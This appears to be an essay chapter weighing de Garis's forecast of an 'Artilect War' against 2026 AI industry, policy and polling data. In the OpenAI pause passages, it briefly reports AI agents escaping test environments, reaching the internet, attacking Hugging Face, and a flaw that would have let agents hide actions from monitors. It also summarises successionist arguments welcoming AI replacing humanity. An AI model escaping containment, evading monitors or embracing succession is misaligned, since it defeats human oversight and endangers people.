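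Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is nearly 30 times NASA's annual budget, although some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary computing. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. De Garis was right that the industry would become too valuable for any government to close down lightly. AI is still not the world's largest industry, however, since the world spends more than $2 trillion a year on crude oil alone.

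Military demand has driven the race less than de Garis expected. In August 2023 the US defence department announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons and vehicles within two years to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, less than 2% of what the four big investors planned to spend. Secret programmes may add to this, but judging by the public figures, the armed forces are a fairly small customer of a civilian industry.

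De Garis predicted that worried researchers would leave military research and that people without such worries would take over, which has partly come true. In 2018, several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, other companies took on the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. However, the protesters objected to drone warfare, not to the intelligence of the machines.

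### An embargo between builders

The rivalry has escalated most over chips. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers, but the bureau's 2023 update restricted most of those too. The bureau tightened the rules again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

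In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its licensing policy for exports of certain chips to China. It had previously refused licences unless there was a special reason to grant one, but *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company may send China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it delivers to customers for use in the United States.

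In November it tightened the rules once more, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about

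12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

For comparison, xAI put 100,000 of these chips into a single data centre in 2024.

In his 2001 draft, de Garis also imagined that countries that had banned intelligent machines would impose an embargo on those that refused to. The real embargo comes from the United States, the country spending the most on building such machines. It is meant to slow China, and the United States would regard it as a failure if it slowed American companies too.

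Still, the controls have produced some of the tools a ban would need. The November rule requires sellers to find out who is behind the customers of a foreign data centre and how much computing power each customer gets. Aguirre's proposed caps on computing power would require much the same information. Governments that wanted to stop superintelligence could therefore start from existing customs law, though they would need China's help to apply it inside China.

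The chip trade also shows that the two forces de Garis described, profit and national security, can work against each other. Nvidia would earn more by selling to China, while American security officials want it to sell less. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) describes a similar split inside the cabinet, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more hawkish. President Trump wants China to get only older chips, but he has pointed out that if American companies don't sell to China, it will make its own.

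### Talking a race into existence

Governments may be racing partly because people keep telling them that they are. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, made this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), adding that talk of a race is dangerous even if none is under way. A government that thinks it is in a race will treat precautions as delays and the other side's researchers as opponents. The other side hears the speeches and speeds up, which confirms the original fear. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and politicians to describe AI as a shared project instead.

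British and American physicists pressed for the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get it first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Critics pointed out that the commission offered hardly any evidence of a similar programme in China.

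China plainly wants to lead in AI, but whether it is racing towards superintelligence is a separate question. Some Chinese companies do have the larger ambition. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. The Chinese state has been more interested in putting AI to use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and that belief in one serves people who want fewer rules in the United States.

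China's chip purchases are ambiguous evidence of whether it is racing to build superintelligence. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China is allowed to buy. A government rushing towards superintelligence would presumably take every good chip it could get. But one that expected a long contest and feared losing its supply again might accept worse chips for some years to build its own chip industry. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, but he was defending American chip policy at the time, so his estimate calls for some caution. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

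The US government's wording has become poor evidence of its aims. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). When a federal agency now promises to lead the world in super intelligence, it may just mean better chatbots. Chinese officials who take the words literally could easily mistake such a promise for a plan to build superintelligence.

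De Garis's argument about military momentum requires only that each side fear the other is racing, whether or not it is. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh strengthen his case to that extent, but they weaken his claim that the momentum is unstoppable. If the momentum depends on what each government believes about the other, rather than on a fixed feature of human nature, better information might reduce it.

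### Companies that want everyone to slow down

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

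OpenAI paused training twice after its agents had broken out of their test environments. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another model in training got limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended all training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they found previously unknown software flaws, moved between machines and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

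Outsiders can't fully judge those repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

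The pauses are some evidence against de Garis's view that people whose careers depended on the machines would hardly ever stop. A leading company stopped at its own expense, although no law required it to. It paused for only about 25 days in total, to repair its safeguards, and then resumed work towards the same goal. Such a short delay makes little difference to the trend that METR measured.

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match that. Musk also endorsed the essay. Trump rejected fears of an AI takeover and said the United States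 could not let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

This essay and Anthropic's decision to give up its promise to pause came less than seven months apart. The two decisions are consistent, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on without it has little reason to stop alone but good reason to want a rule that stops everyone. It may also have more selfish reasons, since a rule that froze everyone's position would benefit the leading companies, and calling for restraint commits them to nothing if the government is sure to refuse. The companies could not simply agree among themselves to slow down, because American competition law generally forbids competitors to make agreements that limit their output. Amodei's second step therefore probably needs government help.

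### The accord and the hotline

The government offered something much milder. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access, set up internal teams to check those controls, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work. Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the country in the lead, with a report due within 120 days, by about early February 2027.

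The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have a board committee review its compliance by that second date. An auditor might well catch the kind of carelessness that preceded the Hugging Face attack. But these commitments don't limit how fast the companies advance or how capable their models may become, which was Amodei's main concern.

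Talks with China had started earlier and then lapsed. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on an official AI dialogue in November 2023, and the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. The next official talks devoted entirely to AI took place in September 2026. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as the first of Trump's second term. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry treated them as part of the trade negotiations.

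At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, with another meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel addresses a danger that de Garis overlooked. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if runaway agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government could convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The two countries could therefore end up fighting over an accident, without any Terrans involved and long before an artilect existed.

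Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that for a hotline to help, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government informs the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Afterwards Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and that this would not affect the competition between them. Trump announced "joint guardrails", though WGCU found no details of what they would be or when they would apply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings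 Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

| Measure | Who can enforce it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | US government, by law | In force, tightened in November |
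| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic only | Replaced in February |
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI only | Both over |
| White House accord | Nobody | First deadline on 31 December |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody | Under discussion |

The only binding measure in the table is designed to hold back a rival. Some other laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and a California law on the most advanced models, bind developers but don't forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. They mainly require companies to assess risks, publish safety plans and report accidents.

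### Rivals who are all building

De Garis's war requires one side that wants to build superintelligence and another that wants to stop it. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and so do OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors. They disagree about who should get there first and who should set the rules. This rivalry is much closer to Goertzel's expectation that people would keep fighting over nations and money.

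The builders are also far more worried than de Garis thought they would be. He expected industry leaders to keep quiet about how intelligent their machines could become, but several now discuss it constantly, and two of the most powerful have asked for a slower pace. De Garis regarded it as a private torment to build the technology while warning the world about it, but that position is now fairly ordinary for the head of an AI company.

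Hardly any of these people are Cosmists in de Garis's sense. They accept some risk of disaster but hope to avoid it, and most expect AI to serve human beings. De Garis wrote that Cosmism would become an "entrenched philosophy" in the defence ministries, but a ministry can want better weapons than its neighbour's without a philosophy about higher beings, and both governments say that humans must stay in charge of those weapons.

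De Garis could reply that 2026 is too early to look for his factions, so the absence of two armed camps is not yet evidence against him. In the 2008 paper, the factions become political parties only once machines nearly match human beings, and the violence comes later. Today's systems write software and break into computers, but few households own a robot nearly as intelligent as the people who live there. On his account, the present contest between states and companies only drives the machines' development to the point where people take sides.

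This is a fair defence, but by the same reasoning the race can't count as evidence for the war. A race between builders would look the same in 2026 whether it was going to end in de Garis's war, a treaty or a machine that nobody could control.

There is a little evidence about how governments behave as AI becomes more frightening. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI. Two months later, after OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super" and promised guardrails together with Xi. De Garis expected fear of the machines to divide people within each country, but here it seems to have brought two rival governments slightly closer together, although they have not yet agreed on any rule that binds them both.

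## Public opinion and organised politics on superintelligence

The war de Garis forecasts could only happen if two large groups of people disagreed about building superintelligence and hated each other enough to kill. By the end of 2026, pollsters had asked Americans about AI many times, and a few had asked specifically about superintelligence. Their polls make it possible to check, at least in the United States, whether such groups are forming.

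### Disagreement, dislike and party

Political scientists use the word *polarization* for several different things. *Issue polarization* means that opinions on a question gather at opposite ends, with few in between. *Affective polarization* means that people on each side dislike the other side, which can happen even when their opinions are close. *Sorting* means that opinions come to follow party lines. This can happen without anyone becoming more extreme, because people who disagree with their party may change their minds or switch parties.

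De Garis's forecast requires people to divide over superintelligence and become hostile enough to kill each other. Both would happen more easily if the division followed party lines, because political parties already have members, money and old grudges, which a new movement would have to build from nothing.

Researchers usually measure dislike with a "feeling thermometer". In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people rate their feelings towards Republicans and Democrats from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), respondents rate people who share their position on an issue and people who oppose it, and the score is the first rating minus the second. Someone who gives 80 to her own side and 33 to the other scores 47, about the average for the study's 1,800 American respondents. No pollster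 seems to have published such a score for supporters and opponents of superintelligence. The evidence on hostility between them is therefore indirect, although there is fairly good evidence on people's opinions about superintelligence.

### Few people want to build it now

The polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted the most detailed survey, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) defines "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. After reading that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Just 16% wanted companies to go ahead, either through normal business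 or as fast as possible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% chose "as quickly as possible".

The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its poll deserves some suspicion, but other polls have found similar majorities. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on the AIMS surveys by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds. The surveys, one in 2021 and two in 2023, collected 3,500 responses, and 63% of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

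Other poll questions cover related topics without naming superintelligence. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) covers a pause on the most capable systems, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers regulation. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) covers feelings about AI, and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers the speed of AI development.

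| Survey | Date and US sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | 2023, adults | Support a ban on AI smarter than humans? | 63% yes |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | Support a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger? | 67% yes, 16% no, 17% unsure |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once safe, 16% go ahead, 16% in between |
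| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026, adults | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% about right |
| Los Angeles Times | September 2026, adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

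None of these resembles the even split in de Garis's audiences, but he allowed only yes or no. If Bryson Gillette had done the same, the 30% who say "never" would have voted no and the 16% who say "go ahead" would have voted yes. The remaining 54% would have had to pick a side. If 34 of those 54 points had gone to yes, the vote would have come out at

16 + 34 = 50%.

The same opinions can therefore produce an even split or a large majority against, depending on the options. But de Garis's question also mentioned the risk that artilects might wipe out humanity, and anyone who wants proof of safety first should answer no to that. If everyone in that group did so, at least 30 + 34 = 64% would vote no, and the yes vote could not exceed 36%. So his wording, taken literally, explains at most 20 of the 34 points between 16% and 50%. The rest is probably because people who attend lectures about godlike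 machines favour building them more than the general public does.

De Garis thought that intelligent and well-educated people would lean towards Cosmism. Bryson Gillette tested how much respondents knew about what current AI can do. Among those who scored high, 13% wanted companies to go ahead with superhuman AI and 72% wanted it stopped or delayed. Among low scorers, the figures were 23% and 49%. But people who work in technology or call themselves experts on AI were keener than average, and de Garis's audiences may have included many of them.

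### The same ban, 42 points apart

Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey on 10 and 11 June 2026 in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

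The institute favours regulation and recruited its respondents from people who sign up for online surveys. Its sample also looks odd because the oldest voters were the most worried, whereas Annenberg and several news polls found the young to be the most negative. But the comparison between the two pairs is still useful, because the same people answered both questions.

Even reversing a question can change the result. In the Sentience Institute's surveys, 71% supported regulation that slows AI, but when asked whether they opposed it, 37% said they did. The shares add up to 108%, which suggests that some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster says. De Garis worded his question so that agreeing meant answering yes, so some of the yes answers he received may reflect the same tendency.

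Few Americans want to stop AI altogether, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most want it to slow down, but most also think the United States must develop it faster than China. The same people hold both views, though the two are hard to reconcile.

*Conditional Values* (2026) discusses work by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, who found that one person can hold both positive and negative attitudes to AI, and that the two don't simply mirror each other. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of respondents called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Only 2% thought it extremely good for society and 17% extremely bad, so the poll does not show issue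 polarization, which would require large groups at both extremes.

De Garis expects fear to grow as machines approach human ability. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT arrived. It was still 52% in June 2026, although AI systems had become far more capable. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, and the June survey came just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so concern may have risen since. In the NBC exit poll for the November midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

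### Parties that changed places

Starting in 2021, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in Pew's surveys, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reposted Pew text. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found the two parties nearly equal, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited.

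Democrats have since become the more negative party on AI. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) describes an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March. Democrats viewed AI negatively by 56% to 20%, while Republicans were evenly split, at 33% each. In the October poll by ABC and its partners, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society and 51% of Republicans called it good. 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

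Trump is a likely reason that Republicans and Democrats differ on AI. Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from their party's leaders, and his government has embraced the AI industry. In March 2025, two months after he returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to a Pew survey reported in The Next Web (2026).

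Americans are beginning to divide by party on whether AI is good, but much less on whether to build superintelligence. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Some of that agreement was easy to get, since hardly anyone favours building a machine that nobody can control.

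Opposition to data centres has also grown in both parties. In Annenberg's interviews with mostly the same people in early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. If the country were polarizing over data centres, opposition in one party should have fallen or stayed flat. People's opinions were not very firm. The correlation between their answers in the two rounds was 0.55, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

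The parties do divide over whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, which any worldwide ban would require. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to do so, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act alone. A Republican could therefore support a ban on superintelligence but oppose the treaty needed to enforce it abroad.

### Abroad, and on Cyborgs

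Few comparable surveys on superintelligence exist from other countries. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern about AI in daily life is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, and as low as 16% in South Korea. In Ipsos polls, about four in five people in China and about two in five Americans have said that AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, although online polls in China reach mainly city dwellers.

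Countries differ from one another more than the American parties do. If opinion on superintelligence followed the same pattern, a dispute over a ban would be more likely to divide governments than people within the same country. That would not fit the civil war in de Garis's 2008 paper, which requires many people on both sides in each country.

The surveys support de Garis on Cyborgs. The Sentience Institute found that 71% of Americans backed a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans and 72% backed a ban on robot-human hybrids. People were at least as hostile to merging with machines as to building a machine smarter than themselves. A majority would have to change its mind before Kurzweil's peaceful merger could happen. Many people dislike a medical technology until they need it, so they might change their minds once the technology could cure blindness or dementia.

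### People who resemble Terrans

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a strategist allied with Trump, and Mike Mullen, who was the top US military officer under presidents of both parties.

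Few political petitions attract such a mixed group of signatories, and that mix is evidence against sorting. The signatories also differ from de Garis's Terrans, who would never accept that an artilect was safe. The statement includes conditions for lifting the ban, even if they might take a century to meet.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in an institute press release that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who want it as quickly as possible from 100%. That counts undecided respondents as opponents, along with those who would let companies proceed through normal business. A better figure for opposition, from his own poll, is 64%.

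PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is the closest thing to a Terran street movement. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe, and it commits its members to peaceful protest. It has groups in many countries, but some of its demonstrations outside AI companies have drawn only a few dozen people, so majority support in polls evidently doesn't always lead to large protests.

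Churches have raised the objection closest to de Garis's own theme. In *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025, the Vatican warned that putting a human artefact in the place of God is idolatry. De Garis hopes that Cosmism will give scientists a god they can build, which is the temptation the Vatican describes. In a more practical letter to Trump that May, American evangelical leaders said they wanted powerful AI tools for curing diseases but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

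Trade unions have mostly fought over jobs. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. American dockworkers struck in 2024 partly over automated ports, and would have objected equally to machines with no intelligence. Most respondents to the Annenberg survey were also worried about work, with 58% expecting AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years and 12% a positive one.

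Opposition to data centres is larger than all of this, and it is the only part of the resistance that regularly stops anything from being built. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion worth of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland, and few mention extinction. But AI itself is part of the objection. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a centre whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and job-protection rules.

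A farmer who blocks a data centre to protect his well slows the building of superintelligence as much as a convinced Terran would. De Garis did not foresee such allies, who are unreliable because a company can offer them cheaper electricity or build somewhere else.

Some of the most determined opponents of superintelligence work for the companies building it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. He stayed in his job and said that the risk from present models was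 low.

Some researchers who fear superintelligence have left the laboratories, as de Garis predicted, but many others with the same fear have stayed and campaign from inside. This makes it harder for two opposing camps to form, because people who fear the machines often work with those who build them, and sometimes build them themselves.

### People who resemble Cosmists

*Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its most eminent supporter is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Sutton argues that humanity has no single authority that could decide to stop developing AI. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and then go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession is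 inevitable and recommends that people welcome it and think of the machines as their offspring.

De Garis started from a similar premise in 1989, when he wrote that a ban would need a world state. Sutton's four steps are plausible, though none is certain. For example, governments without a common ruler have agreed to destroy their stocks of smallpox and chemical weapons, with a few exceptions and violations. But even if all four steps are true, they show only that machines will end up in charge. Parents usually welcome being outlived by their children because they love them and expect them to carry on something the parents value. Sutton would need to show that people have similar reasons to welcome being succeeded by a superintelligence.

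Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is often cited as a successionist because of one argument with Elon Musk. Musk has said that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over future digital minds. Musk runs a competing company and has reason to make Page look reckless, but Tegmark, who was at the party where they argued, gives a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page has not set out his views in public, so it is unclear whether he would accept the end of humanity or was just enjoying a debate.

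*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a movement that began on social media in 2022 and wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as "Beff Jezos". He argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this happen. An early statement of its principles denies any special loyalty to biological life, which sounds Cosmist. However, the laws of physics don't determine what people should want, and the fact that a process uses up energy quickly, as a forest fire does, doesn't make it desirable. Many followers seem to like e/acc mainly as a cheerful reply to people who predict doom, or because they work in start-ups and dislike regulation.

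Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research company, is closer to de Garis. He wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. In 2025 he invited about a hundred guests, many of them from the AI industry, to a mansion in San Francisco to discuss the idea. His "Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix" sorts people along two axes, one running from preserving humanity as it is to creating minds far beyond it, and the other from open competition to strict central control.

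The first axis closely resembles de Garis's line from Terrans through Cyborgs to Cosmists. De Garis published his scheme decades earlier, and Faggella works on the same question, so some influence is likely. The resemblance alone does not prove it, because anyone who asked how far intelligence should go would probably arrive at a similar line. The second axis is an improvement, because de Garis's scheme has no place for someone like Faggella, who hopes for a successor but wants governments to coordinate first to avoid building the wrong one. Such a patient Cosmist could support the same treaty as a Terran for a hundred years before they had to disagree.

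Nobody has counted the successionists. The 5% of Americans who want superhuman AI as quickly as possible must include many who want medicines, profits or victory over China, so committed successionists are probably a very small group. They are easily confused with other AI enthusiasts, such as the investor Marc Andreessen. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) names Beff Jezos among its patron saints and compares slowing AI to murder, but it does so because AI could save human lives. A Cosmist would consider that a minor reason to build a godlike machine.

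Ordinary supporters of AI have similarly practical reasons. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected it to help medical research, far more than for any of the other 12 areas covered. Balara (2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, while eight in ten favoured a careful approach. Unlike de Garis's Cosmists, someone who supports AI because she wants a cancer drug or a stronger army would change sides if she came to believe it would exterminate her family.

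Even when Trump promised the United Nations in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence," he was talking about growth and an industry bigger than the Industrial Revolution. His remarks suggested that he did not know the word's technical meaning, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Money for two kinds of builder

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that may raise unlimited sums. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026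 election* (2026).

Public First and Leading the Future fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Bores lost in June. In November, Public First won 10 of the 17 races in which it backed a candidate and Leading the Future won 41 of 48, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats.

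These networks do not correspond to Cosmists and Terrans, since NDTV Profit describes both as unabashed promoters of AI that rely largely on money from the technology industry. They mainly disagree over whether Congress should pass a national law that overrides state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Bores's law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report incidents, but allows them to keep developing those models. Both networks also backed candidates from both parties. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

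The wealthiest donors have taken sides between the parties more than voters have. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mainly to Republican campaigns. Several Democrats in turn campaigned against data centres and AI billionaires, and their party won the House of Representatives. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because Democrats also won across the country for other reasons. But politicians tend to repeat what they believe worked, so the parties may be further apart on AI by the 2028 presidential election.

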